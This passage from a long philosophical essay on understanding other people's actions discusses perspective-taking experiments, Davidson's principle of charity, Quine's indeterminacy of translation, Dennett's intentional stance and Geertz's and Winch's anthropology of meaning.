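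One can also defend simulation as evidence by comparing it to an instrument. If an observer's imagined choices have usually matched what people went on to do, he has some reason to trust the next one, much as he trusts a thermometer that has been right before. His record would make an interpretation more probable even before anyone tested it separately, at least where the agent resembles the people he has been right about. But this argument requires a good record, and people rarely keep track of how often their imagined choices match what others do.

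These replies leave intact Abel's main point that imagining a motive does not establish that the agent had it. The sociologist Duncan Watts has more recently revived Abel's position. Turco and Zuckerman, who object to Watts's view, quote him as conceding only that Verstehen could "be viewed as a source of plausible hypotheses", which is almost exactly the role Abel allowed it in 1948.

### Twenty-four experiments on trying harder

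In psychology, perspective taking means imagining another person's point of view from what one already knows. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested whether it helps people judge others more accurately. They first described some of their experiments to 336 people recruited online. One group of participants would take a test of interpersonal judgement without special instructions, and another would take it while putting themselves in the other person's shoes. About 68 per cent of the 336 expected the second group to do better, and the rest were evenly split between expecting it to do worse and expecting no difference.

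In fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in photographs of faces or postures, chose the word that fitted a pair of eyes, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether someone on video was lying. Participants told to take the other person's perspective said they had tried harder to do so than the control group, so they evidently followed the instruction. Overall, they were slightly less accurate than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the differences in individual experiments were statistically significant, and those few did not replicate reliably. For example, perspective taking lowered accuracy in one experiment on smiles but raised it in the next.

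In nine further experiments the participants mostly had more information. Some predicted which activities their own partner enjoyed or how the partner would respond to statements of opinion. Others predicted a stranger's taste in films, jokes or art. In one experiment, business students acted out a twenty-minute performance review between a manager who was sure of promotion and a superior who thought it unlikely, then guessed what their counterpart had thought of it. Perspective takers' guesses were a little further off on average than other participants'. The two groups did not differ reliably in how well their guesses correlated with the real answers or in how many guesses were exactly right.

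The researchers had expected perspective taking to help and kept looking for conditions in which it would. They couldn't explain why it sometimes made people less accurate. Telling people to think hard did not reproduce the effect, so overthinking probably doesn't fully explain it. Telling people to follow their intuitions also made them less accurate.

Imagining another person's perspective can do harm when it starts from a false belief. Epley describes a simulated conference in which four people represented fishing groups that had to share a dwindling stock of cod. After twenty-five minutes of discussion, each decided how much to catch. Participants who first considered what each of the others would think was a fair catch became more distrustful and selfish, and their fish ran out fastest. People in such disputes tend to believe the other side is greedier than it is, and thinking carefully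 about the others gave that belief more influence over participants' decisions.

### Less egocentric, but no more accurate

Someone who relies less on his own point of view does not necessarily get closer to somebody else's. In one story that psychologists use to measure egocentric bias, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and while she is away her sister moves it to a red one. Participants say how likely Vicki is to look in each container. They show bias to the extent that their own knowledge of where the violin is raises the probability they give to the red one. Eyal and colleagues used this story in four of their experiments and found that perspective taking reduced the bias.

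With Vicki, less bias means a better answer because she and the participants are bound to disagree. Usually, though, an observer doesn't know beforehand whether the other person agrees with him. Married couples, for example, may agree about most things, and Eyal and colleagues cite research by Stephen Hoch, who found that spouses would have predicted each other better if they had assumed that they shared the same opinions. A wife who moves her guesses away from her own answers because her husband is a different person may also move them away from his.

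In one experiment with couples, the correlation between people's own opinions and what they predicted for their partners was .57 in the control group and .37 among perspective takers, so the instruction to take the partner's perspective had made them less egocentric. The correlation between their predictions and the partners' real opinions was almost the same in both groups (.48 for controls and .46 for perspective takers). Perspective takers did get more items exactly right (6.00 out of 21, against 4.89 for controls), but in another experiment with couples and the same statements they got slightly fewer.

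Studies that pick only topics on which two sides disagree can make perspective taking look more useful than it is. If researchers ask Democrats about Republicans' views only on issues that divide the parties, a Democrat who moves away from his own opinion will score better even if he has learned nothing about Republicans. Eyal and colleagues compare this to predicting a two-headed coin, where a person will do better if he stops favouring tails. Someone with real insight would be able to tell the issues on which the two sides differ from those on which they agree.

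### Asking instead of imagining

The last experiment compared perspective taking with what the researchers call perspective getting, which means learning someone's point of view by asking and listening. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner, the predictor, guessed how the other would rate twenty statements, such as "I like to pay cash whenever possible" and "Our family is too heavily in debt today", on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

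Predictors in the control group could use any strategy. Those in the perspective-taking group spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, and then made their guesses. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all twenty statements, or about half of them. They discussed the answers without using numbers, so a predictor who heard "yes, mostly" still had to decide what rating that meant. The researchers then separated the couples, and the partners gave their ratings.

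| | No set strategy | Imagined partner's day | Asked about half (even / odd items) | Asked about all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hits out of 20 | 4.90 | 3.95 | 7.43 / 6.35 | 8.60 |
| Average error in scale points | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.15 / 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of guesses with real ratings | .50 | .39 | .65 / .66 | .81 |
| Hits the predictors thought they had | 12.60 | 13.48 | 14.45 / 13.53 | 14.80 |
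| Confidence, 0 to 10 | 7.30 | 7.05 | 7.00 / 6.65 | 7.55 |

After ten years with their partners, predictors in the control group scored only 4.90 hits, compared with just under three for random guessing on a seven-point scale. Imagining the partner's day did not help. The drop to 3.95 hits could easily be chance (p = .20), but the increase in average error was statistically significant. Asking about every statement raised the hits to 8.60 and cut the average error by about 40 per cent. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest. The researchers had expected this because the questionnaire's statements are largely unrelated to one another. Outside such a questionnaire, one answer often helps predict the next.

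The researchers admit it is hardly surprising that people do better on a test after hearing most of the answers. They also point out that the conversation may have changed opinions as well as revealed them. Couples who had discussed all the statements agreed somewhat more than couples in the control group.

More surprisingly, confidence did not differ reliably between the groups and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Predictors who had just interviewed their partner felt about as sure as those who had spent five minutes imagining, and everyone thought they had got far more right than they had. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, conclude that people seem largely unable to tell, while reading a mind, whether their method is a good one. The couples' results fairly directly demonstrate Weber's warning that an interpretation may be very clear and still be wrong, and Abel's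 that the sense of having understood confirms nothing.

### What this means for re-enactment

The experiments do not show that Collingwood and Goldman were wrong, because the control groups were also trying to work out what somebody thought or felt. If simulation theory is true, those groups were probably simulating already, and the researchers varied only whether participants were told to do so. To test simulation itself, a study would have to stop one group from doing it.

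Research on sympathy suggests that people imagine others' feelings without being told to. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe et al., 2020) pooled experiments in which participants learned about a person in distress. Participants told to remain objective reported less concern than those given no instructions, while those told to imagine the person's feelings did not report significantly more. The analysis covered concern, not how accurately participants imagined the person's feelings.

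The tasks also differ from what Collingwood had in mind. His historian has an edict, knows something of the circumstances, and reconstructs the problem the emperor was trying to solve. Liking to pay cash doesn't solve a problem, or at least none that the predictor knew of, so there was no reasoning to follow and little to re-enact. Naming the emotion in a photograph is closer to Stueber's basic empathy, which he distinguishes from re-enactment. The performance review comes closest to Collingwood's case, since both sides had purposes and had talked at length. Perspective taking didn't help there either, though that was one experiment with 101 students.

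In all these tests, too, the experimenter told participants to ask themselves the questions. Outside experiments, people often get no such prompt. After the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Tony Hayward, then the chief executive of BP, told the public that he would like his life back. It might have helped him to spend a minute imagining how that would sound to people who had lost their livelihoods, even without any new information. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective taking can bring to mind things a person knows but would otherwise have overlooked, but they found no sign that it makes that knowledge more accurate.

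Where an observer has the wrong information or too little, asking may be the only remedy, but it doesn't replace imagination entirely. Epley retells a story from an American officer in Afghanistan, whose unit gave civilians a phone number for reporting Taliban fighters. The officer estimated that they spent two million dollars on billboards and banners, but hardly anyone called. The Americans assumed that people didn't know the number or didn't want to turn the fighters in. When they finally asked, they learned that many people had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the mobile phone towers before coming into town. This is only one officer's account, but it shows how asking and imagination can work together. The officers had to ask to find out about the towers. Once they knew, they could put themselves in the civilians' place and see why so few people called, without needing a theory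 of Afghan psychology.

Another experiment, by Zhou, Majka and Epley, shows that one's own reactions can be a good guide to how someone else feels. Participants guessed how a person had felt about a series of emotionally powerful pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, while others looked at the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, although people greatly overestimated how well they could read the faces. Simulation theorists could have predicted this, since anyone who looks at the same picture starts from the same input and need only react. But this method depends on the two people reacting alike. For example, a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded learns something about suddenly going blind, but very little about having been blind from birth.

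## Interpreting an agent by assuming it is rational

When an opponent makes a strange move, a chess player usually asks what plan would make it a good move, rather than trying to feel what the opponent feels. People often interpret other behaviour the same way, by looking for beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable. The method fails if the agent is unreasonable, and even a perfectly reasonable agent's behaviour usually fits more than one set of beliefs and desires.

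### Two people with umbrellas

In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson describes a choice as generally the product of two things: how much the agent values the possible consequences, and how likely she thinks they are. Suppose Ann and Ben both leave home with an umbrella. Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain but doesn't much mind getting wet, which she would rate at 5 points of unpleasantness. Ben puts the chance at only 10 per cent, but he is wearing a new suede jacket and rates a soaking at 40. For both of them, carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth 3 points. It is reasonable to carry one if the chance of rain multiplied by the unpleasantness of getting wet comes to more than the nuisance:

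- Ann: 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is more than 3.
- Ben: 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is more than 3.

An observer who sees the umbrellas can't tell which person expects rain and which is worried about a jacket. Finding out how much each would pay to hire an umbrella wouldn't help, because an umbrella is worth the same to both. A 20 per cent chance of rain and a dislike of 20 for getting wet would also fit, as would any other pair that multiplies to 4. A man who loves getting wet might even carry an umbrella because he believes that carrying one makes it rain.

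The observer can learn more by seeing what Ann and Ben do when something changes. If both hear a forecast of 50 per cent and believe it, Ann's total falls to 2.5 and she leaves her umbrella at home, while Ben's rises to 20 and he takes his. But the observer has to know that they believed the forecast. If Ann distrusts forecasters and sticks to 80 per cent, she takes her umbrella too, and the observer can't distinguish her from Ben.

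This difficulty is general enough that computer scientists have proved theorems about it for machines, but an observer can overcome it with a person who can answer questions. In *Truth and Probability*, an essay Davidson cites, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how bets can separate belief from desire. In a simple version, the observer offers Ann a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if she draws a winning card from a pack of a hundred. He adds winning cards until she prefers the pack, which should happen at about eighty if she thinks rain is 80% likely. The prize is the same either way, so how much she wants it doesn't affect her choice. Once he knows how likely she thinks rain is, he can tell from her decisions about the umbrella how much she minds getting wet.

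This works only if Ann chooses consistently and understands "if it rains" as the observer does. He may also learn everything she believes and wants without learning why she took the umbrella, since she may have had several good reasons and acted on only one. Davidson calls the belief and desire behind an action its "primary reason". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the reason an agent acted on is the one that caused the action.

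### Quine's field linguist

Bets are no use to an observer who doesn't know the agent's language. In *Word and Object*, W. V. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist in this position. A rabbit runs past, a man whose language she doesn't know at all says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she has already worked out his words for "yes" and "no". He says yes when she points to another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and no when she points to an owl. After enough trials, she can be confident that what prompts him to agree to "Gavagai" would prompt her to agree to "Lo, a rabbit".

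But a second linguist might translate the same word as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", thinking that these people recognise only parts, not whole objects. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached ear, so every trial that supports the first translation supports the second. "Rabbit time-slice", meaning a brief stage in a rabbit's history, fits equally well.

To remedy this, the linguist could point twice and ask "Is this the same rabbit as that?", but she would first have to know which of the man's words means "the same". The reference article *Quine Willard van Orman* explains that another translation that fits all the evidence would turn her question into "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and the man would answer yes to either question.

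The umbrella case is one of underdetermination. The evidence fits several incompatible interpretations, but Ann had a definite opinion about the rain, whether or not anyone could discover it. Quine makes the stronger claim that there is no fact about which translation of "gavagai" is right. He calls this the indeterminacy of translation. He argues that people learn language entirely from observing what others say and do, and infers that a word's meaning includes nothing beyond what such observations could settle. Someone who thinks speakers know directly what they mean will reject that inference.

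Quine also gave a real example, the Japanese phrase for "five oxen", which has an extra word between the number and the noun. One can treat this word as part of the number, making a form of "five" for counting animals, or attach it to the noun, which then means cattle in general, so that the phrase is closer to "five head of cattle". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him as saying that between these accounts "there is no question of right and wrong".

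This kind of indeterminacy rarely matters to an observer who wants to understand an action. A hunter who throws a spear at a rabbit also throws it at undetached rabbit-parts, and under either translation he is trying to get food. The indeterminacy would matter more if two equally good interpretations differed on what he was trying to do.

### How charity breaks the circle

Davidson, who had been Quine's student, imagined an interpreter who has to discover both what a speaker believes and what his words mean. He called this radical interpretation. In Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he does so. If she knows only that he holds "Gavagai" true, she doesn't know what the sentence means or what he believes. She could work out either one if she knew the other, but she can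 observe only their combined result.

People solve small versions of this problem all the time. In Davidson's example, you and a friend are watching a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller mast stands. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch than that he has misjudged the mast's position. You reinterpret his word to avoid attributing an unlikely belief to him.

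You can do this because you already understand nearly everything else he says. Davidson thinks an interpreter who starts with no such understanding must assume that she and the speaker agree about most things. She gives each sentence a meaning that, in her own opinion, makes it true in the circumstances in which the speaker holds it true. This is the principle of charity. Davidson took the name from the philosopher N. L. Wilson and later admitted that it was a misnomer, since kindness has nothing to do with it. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, divides the principle into two demands, that the interpreter should find the speaker's beliefs consistent with one another and that she should find them correct about the things around him.

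Both demands are defaults that the interpreter can give up as she learns more. Davidson lets her take into account simplicity, guesses about how a society has shaped its members, and errors she can explain. If the man says "Gavagai" at dusk in front of a rabbit-sized stone, she should conclude that he mistook it for a rabbit, not that the word means "rabbit or stone".

Lee's ox shows how hard it can be even to collect the evidence. An interpreter who was learning the Ju/'hoansi's language from scratch and assumed they were telling the truth might have decided that their word for "thin" meant "fat", or perhaps "freshly killed". Davidson's interpreter would avoid this mistake, because she starts from what people hold true, and nobody thought the ox was thin. But she would first have to notice that the Ju/'hoansi were not speaking sincerely, which Lee missed even though he knew the language.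 Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, point out that holding a sentence true is already an attitude to its meaning, although Davidson thinks an interpreter can recognise this attitude before she knows what the sentence means.

### Whether an agent could be wrong about most things

Davidson concludes that if charity is the only way to interpret a speaker's language, no interpreter could ever have good grounds for deciding that the speaker is wrong about most things. If a translation has people telling each other that rivers burn, that fish nest in trees and that their children are made of wood, the sensible response is to reject the translation. Davidson writes that if we want to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters."

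So far this claim is only about interpreters. To extend it to agents, Davidson needs another premise. *Davidson’s philosophy of language of the field linguist* quotes him as saying that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn". If so, even a fully informed interpreter could not make sense of an agent whose beliefs were mostly false, and Davidson concludes that there is no such agent.

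An obvious weakness of charity is that it gives the interpreter agreement, not necessarily truth. Two people who share many false beliefs could understand each other perfectly. Davidson replied by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world. She would use the same method as the rest of us and find that we mostly agree with her, and since she is always right, we must be mostly right too. As Pritchard explains, this reply probably doesn't work. An interpreter who already knew what would cause a speaker to assent to any sentence may not need charity. Kirk Ludwig objected that one could equally imagine an interpreter who is wrong about nearly everything, and "prove" by the same reasoning that most of our beliefs are false. In 1999 Davidson said he regretted introducing the all-knowing interpreter.

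Davidson's better argument concerns how a belief comes to be about one thing rather than another. When two people both react to a rabbit and notice each other's reactions, he thinks the shared cause of those reactions fixes what their thoughts are about. If rabbits have regularly prompted a man's "gavagai" thoughts, then those thoughts are about rabbits, and they can't all be mistaken thoughts about something else. According to *Conceptual schemes* (Lepore, 1998), this role of causes limits how much of what a person believes can be false and how far others' beliefs can differ from ours.

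Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to what Davidson calls our plainest beliefs. Someone can be right about rabbits, rain and furniture but wrong about medicine, the gods and what his neighbours think of him. An interpreter therefore has good reason to assume that Ann knows what umbrellas are for, but little reason to assume that she is right about the weather. One can also dispute the premise that an interpreter could learn everything there is to learn. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions Davidson's habit of approaching belief from the interpreter's side, but does not claim that his view of belief is wrong.

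### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the assumption of rationality into a general method of prediction. He introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and similar states to them. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer calculates from its physical make-up. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the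 standard as needed.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gives the example of someone throwing a brick at a person. Anybody can predict that the person will duck. Predicting it from physics would require tracing the light from the brick to the eye and then the chemistry from the optic nerve to the muscles, which nobody could do in time.

His most elaborate example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the computer's next move by working through hundreds of thousands of steps for every cell. If he realised that it was playing chess, he could look for white's best move instead. This would save an enormous amount of work, although he would sometimes be wrong, because the program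 might play badly or a stray group of cells might break the machine.

Critics have complained that almost anything can count as an agent on this view, even a thermostat, which "wants" the room at twenty degrees and "believes" that it is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests that we should ascribe beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanical explanation covers everything it does. But a person may cancel a picnic, buy boots and bring in the washing, which have little in common except that she does them all because she expects rain.

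### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way patterns are. He prints pictures of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form thick bars, with some random dots added. Such a picture can be described by listing every dot, or much more briefly by saying "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". In Dennett's view, a pattern exists if there is a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. Ben's fear for his jacket is real by this standard, because it sums up and predicts a good deal of behaviour that would otherwise take a very long description.

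Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who both know a woman called Ella and have each formed an account of what she believes and wants. Their accounts mostly agree, and both predict her behaviour far better than chance. But they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each man treats his own failed predictions as noise. If Ella does kill herself, as Brown predicted, Jones may still have done better on other occasions, and there may be no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve his account. Dennett holds that in such a case there is no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

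The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed. He thought that beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language, and that behaviour reveals them imperfectly because other processes interfere. If he is right, Brown and Jones could predict Ella equally well and both be wrong about what she believes. Davidson accepts that several interpretations may be equally good, but compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because either scale gives the same prediction about whether the pond will freeze, while Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do.

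Common sense supports Fodor's side. Suppose two pupils give the same correct answers to a hundred multiplication problems, one by calculating and the other by memorising the answer sheet. An observer who assumes that both are calculating will predict all hundred answers but be right about only one pupil. Dennett can accept this example, because a new problem would expose the pupil who memorised the sheet. His claim is about interpretations that no further behaviour would distinguish. A realist who insists that one of those interpretations is true needs evidence that the brain contains something it describes. Dennett objects that Fodor has gone far ahead of the evidence, not that he must be wrong. The objection is fair, but it also means that Dennett's indeterminacy is only a possibility, and nobody has shown how often it arises with real people.

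Dennett's view also doesn't allow people to interpret Ella however they like. An interpretation becomes implausible once its defenders have to say that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and so didn't believe the gun was loaded. He also denies that patterns of belief are mere descriptions with no effect on what happens. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts the crowd much better than its colour or lettering does.

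### People who reason badly

People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and an interpreter who assumes that they reason well will misread them. Imagine a man at a roulette table who doubles his bet on red after black has come up six times in a row. On a fair wheel, red is no more likely than before, and if the wheel is biased, it probably favours black. An interpreter who insists that the man has reasoned correctly will have to explain the bet by some odd desire, such as a fondness for red, when the man probably thinks that red is due.

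A charitable interpreter can also miss a mistake by reinterpreting people's words. In a problem by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. As with the yawl, an interpreter can conclude either that people are mistaken or that they mean something different by the word. If she always concludes the second, she will never discover that anyone reasons badly. To check, she could ask people to explain the options in their own words, or see which one they would bet on.

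Defenders of charity can correctly reply that Davidson allowed for explicable error and that Dennett lowers his standard of rationality when he has to, but these allowances make the principle vaguer. Stephen Stich notes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that Dennett leaves the full account of rational behavior to a theory that has yet to be developed. Until then, interpreters must rely mostly on their own idea of what is reasonable. An interpreter who finds a foreign practice absurd may then explain away what people plainly say about it, or conclude that they cannot reason properly. Scholars have accused one another of both errors in a long dispute about the Azande of central Africa.

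The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). His principle of humanity requires the interpreter to suppose that an agent's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as her own are. In Dennett's wording, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, she should attribute the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". She can therefore attribute a false belief if she might have formed it too. The French soldiers who took Cohen for a spy were wrong, but anyone who knew as little about the trade pact might have thought the same. The principle also allows for the gambler's mistake, because most people have felt that a colour was due.

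The principle of humanity is the better rule for interpreting real people because it is based on what somebody in the agent's position would believe, and people who are poorly placed to know the truth form false beliefs. But it still uses the interpreter as the standard. She has to imagine what she would believe in the agent's circumstances, so she is open to all the errors of simulation. She may fail to recognise a mistake that she would never make herself. Even so, assuming agreement often helps when the two people are similar, as it would have helped Hoch's married couples.

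Some actions don't seem to aim at anything. During a power cut, a man walks into the kitchen and flicks the light switch, although he knows the power is off. It would be silly to suppose he secretly believes the light will work. An observer can say that he acted out of habit before he thought, and that the habit is reasonable because it nearly always gets him light. That explains the act through the history of the habit, and he would probably agree that he wasn't trying to do anything.

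A woman who tears up a photograph of her former husband is harder to fit into the scheme. She does it on purpose, but she doesn't believe it will hurt him or bring her any advantage. It would be sensible to say that she is angry and wants to express it by tearing up his picture. An interpreter determined to find a belief and a goal might decide instead that she thinks the damage will somehow reach him, which is less sensible. The first explanation gives her a desire and a reason that other people can follow. But the interpreter can't derive it from the assumption that she is rational, because nothing in logic or the theory of choice connects being angry with a man to tearing a piece of paper. He must already know what a photograph of someone means to the people who keep it.

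## Learning the concepts the agent acts with

Anyone who has kept a photograph of somebody can understand a woman who tears up a photograph of her former husband. An observer who has never seen a photograph can imagine himself in her position and assume she is rational, but still see only a person tearing up a piece of paper. He lacks a concept that she acts with, and has to learn it before he can guess what would be reasonable for her.

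Anthropologists encounter this constantly, so they have done much of the work on how an observer learns such concepts. They and the philosophers who read them have also argued for decades about whether the observer may then judge those concepts by his own standards.

### Descriptions from inside and outside

The American linguist Kenneth Pike introduced the words "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s, taking them from phonemics and phonetics. Geertz (1974) explains in *From the Native's Point of View* that phonetics classifies speech sounds by their acoustic properties, and phonemics by their function in a particular language. English speakers breathe out a puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not in "spin". Few notice, because no two English words differ only in that puff. In Hindi, the puff distinguishes *phal*, a fruit, from *pal*, a moment. A phonetician would hear both sounds in recordings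 of either language, but would have to learn from the speakers where the difference matters.

Pike extended the distinction to everything people do. An etic description uses categories the observer brings with him and could use anywhere, while an emic description uses the distinctions the participants make. Lee's estimate of his ox's weight was an etic description, and it was right. Anyone who wants to know whether the guests will go hungry needs that sort of description. But to see why people called the ox thin, Lee had to learn what a kill meant to the Ju/'hoansi.

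Geertz prefers the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut's terms, "experience-near" and "experience-distant". People use experience-near concepts without effort to describe what they and their neighbours see, feel or think, while specialists use experience-distant concepts for their own purposes. "Love" is experience-near, while "object cathexis", a psychoanalyst's term for emotional investment in somebody, is experience-distant. The difference is one of degree, since "phobia" is further from experience than "fear" but nearer than most psychiatric terms. Geertz thinks ethnographers need both kinds of concept. A researcher who used only the participants' concepts would produce "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch", and one who used only specialist concepts would write it as a geometer might.

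People rarely notice that their experience-near concepts are concepts at all. As Geertz asks, "What else could you call a hippopotamus?" So an observer can't simply ask for a list of them. Hakekgose and Tomazo could explain the insults once Lee asked, but nobody had thought to warn him, because to them this was just how people talk about meat.

Geertz was writing after the publication of the private diary of Bronislaw Malinowski, the anthropologist who had done most to create the image of the fieldworker as exceptionally empathetic. In the diary, Malinowski is rude about the people he lived with and often wishes he were elsewhere. Geertz concludes that whatever Malinowski understood about them can't have come from unusual closeness. The diary is good evidence that a researcher needn't like people to learn how they think, but weaker evidence against the role of imagination, because someone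 can work out another person's reasons while finding him irritating.

### Going back and forth between a word and a way of life

The Balinese word *lek* shows how an observer might learn one of these concepts. Geertz thinks *lek*, usually translated as "shame", is closer to stage fright, the fear of performing one's public role so badly that the private person shows through. He reached this reading by considering the word alongside other Balinese customs, especially the ways people name one another. Parents call their children "first-born", "second-born", "third-born" and "fourth-born", counting the stillborn, and then start again, so a man called "first-born" could be his parents' first, fifth or ninth child. Geertz takes this, together with the caste titles and kinship terms, as a sign that the Balinese see a person as the temporary holder of a lasting role. If they do, failing in that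 role would be frightening in much the same way as forgetting one's lines on stage.

Geertz needed some idea of Balinese life as a whole to understand the word, and he got that idea from words like it. This is the hermeneutic circle, a term he credits to Dilthey. People learning a game face the same circularity and still learn it. Understanding what a catcher's mitt is requires knowing something about baseball, and understanding baseball requires knowing about the equipment and the plays. A newcomer starts with a rough idea of both and uses each to correct the other.

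An observer may also go round the circle without correcting anything. If he decides early that Balinese life is a kind of theatre, he will read *lek* as stage fright and then cite that reading as evidence for his view. Geertz admits that sweeping characterisations of this sort are usually somewhat implausible. He had also warned in his essay on thick description that coherence can't be the main test of an account, since nothing is so coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story".

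Geertz's remedy is thick description. The researcher starts from a particular event, records what particular people said and did, and works out what each of them took the event to be. For Cohen's sheep, she has to distinguish what the seizure meant to Cohen, to the tribesmen and to the French, and then explain how these three interpretations came together in the same event. The description is good if it distinguishes winks from twitches, and real winks from parodies.

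Some anthropologists wanted instead to write down the rules of a culture, meaning whatever a person has to know to behave acceptably in it. Geertz objects that rules don't determine what people do. Cohen could have given up his claim because the French had banned the trade pact, and the robbers' tribe could have fought. Even an observer who knew all the rules would have had to be there, or talk to someone who was, to find out what happened.

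Geertz doubts that "verification" is the right word for checking such an account and prefers "appraisal". But a reader is badly placed to appraise it, because nearly everything she knows about the sheep comes from Geertz. He was interpreting what his informant told him, and the informant was interpreting what Cohen and the French were doing.

### Whether an interpretation can ever meet the facts

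The philosopher Charles Taylor generalized this difficulty in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), arguing that no uninterpreted data could settle a dispute over what an action means. When someone challenges our interpretation of an action, we defend it by pointing to other things the agent said or did. But these support our interpretation only if we have interpreted them correctly too. If the challenger reads them differently, we can offer further readings, but at some point we can only hope that they come to see what we see.

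Taylor illustrated this with bargaining. In one society, people think of themselves as independent parties who negotiate, make offers and break off talks. In a traditional Japanese village, as he describes it, decisions rest on consensus, and people have no idea of separate parties striking a deal. A political scientist who records that the villagers "bargained for two hours" may be right about the time but wrong about what they were doing. She can't fix this by recording more carefully, because describing the activity as bargaining is already an interpretation.

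The obvious reply, which McCarthy makes, is that interpretations yield predictions that can fail. Taylor could answer that someone must still decide what happened. If an observer predicts that a villager will refuse an offer, and the man smiles and pours tea, an interpreter has to say whether he refused. Taylor seems right that evidence about meaning is never entirely free of interpretation, but the evidence need not depend on the particular interpretation in dispute. Rival interpreters often agree on a good deal, and facts they both accept can show that one of them is wrong. Everyone at the butchering could see that the ox was fat, and that counted against Lee's first theory whatever anyone thought about insults.

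### Winch and the Azande

The most famous case concerns the Azande, who live where the watersheds of the Nile and the Congo meet. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent about twenty months with them and published his classic book on them in 1937. In the chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, he writes, "Witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist," but adds that the idea of witchcraft gives the Azande a way to explain misfortune and a standard way to respond to it.

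His best-known example is a granary that collapses on the people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites eat through the supports and that people sat underneath to escape the heat. They blame witchcraft for the granary falling at the very moment when these people were there. A European would call this a coincidence. To find out who is responsible, a Zande may consult an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and asking a question. The answer depends on whether the bird dies. He then checks it by putting the question the other way round to a second bird.

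Evans-Pritchard noticed an apparent contradiction in what the Azande believed about witchcraft. They told him that it is a substance in the body, which a man inherits from his father and a woman from her mother. Since a Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, it seems that if one man is a witch, all the men of his clan must be. The Azande could follow this argument but did not accept its conclusion, and in practice suspected only a witch's close relatives on his father's side. Evans-Pritchard thought the contradiction didn't trouble them because they had no theoretical interest in the subject.

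The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) that Evans-Pritchard was the one who was mistaken. He started from a premise in his earlier book, *The Idea of a Social Science*, that people act on concepts and that these concepts get their sense from shared practices. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, give the example of war, which we can't understand if we describe only the physical fighting and leave out the ideas of those who fight.

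Winch's next premise extends this from ordinary concepts to the concept of reality. *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2000) quotes him as holding that what is real and unreal "shows itself in the sense that language has". In Winch's view, someone who wanted to settle whether God exists by experiment, as a physicist settles whether a particle exists, would have misunderstood what believers are talking about.

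From this he infers that standards of rationality may differ between societies. All languages require some consistency, but to find out what counts as consistent in a particular activity, we have to look at how the activity fits into people's lives.

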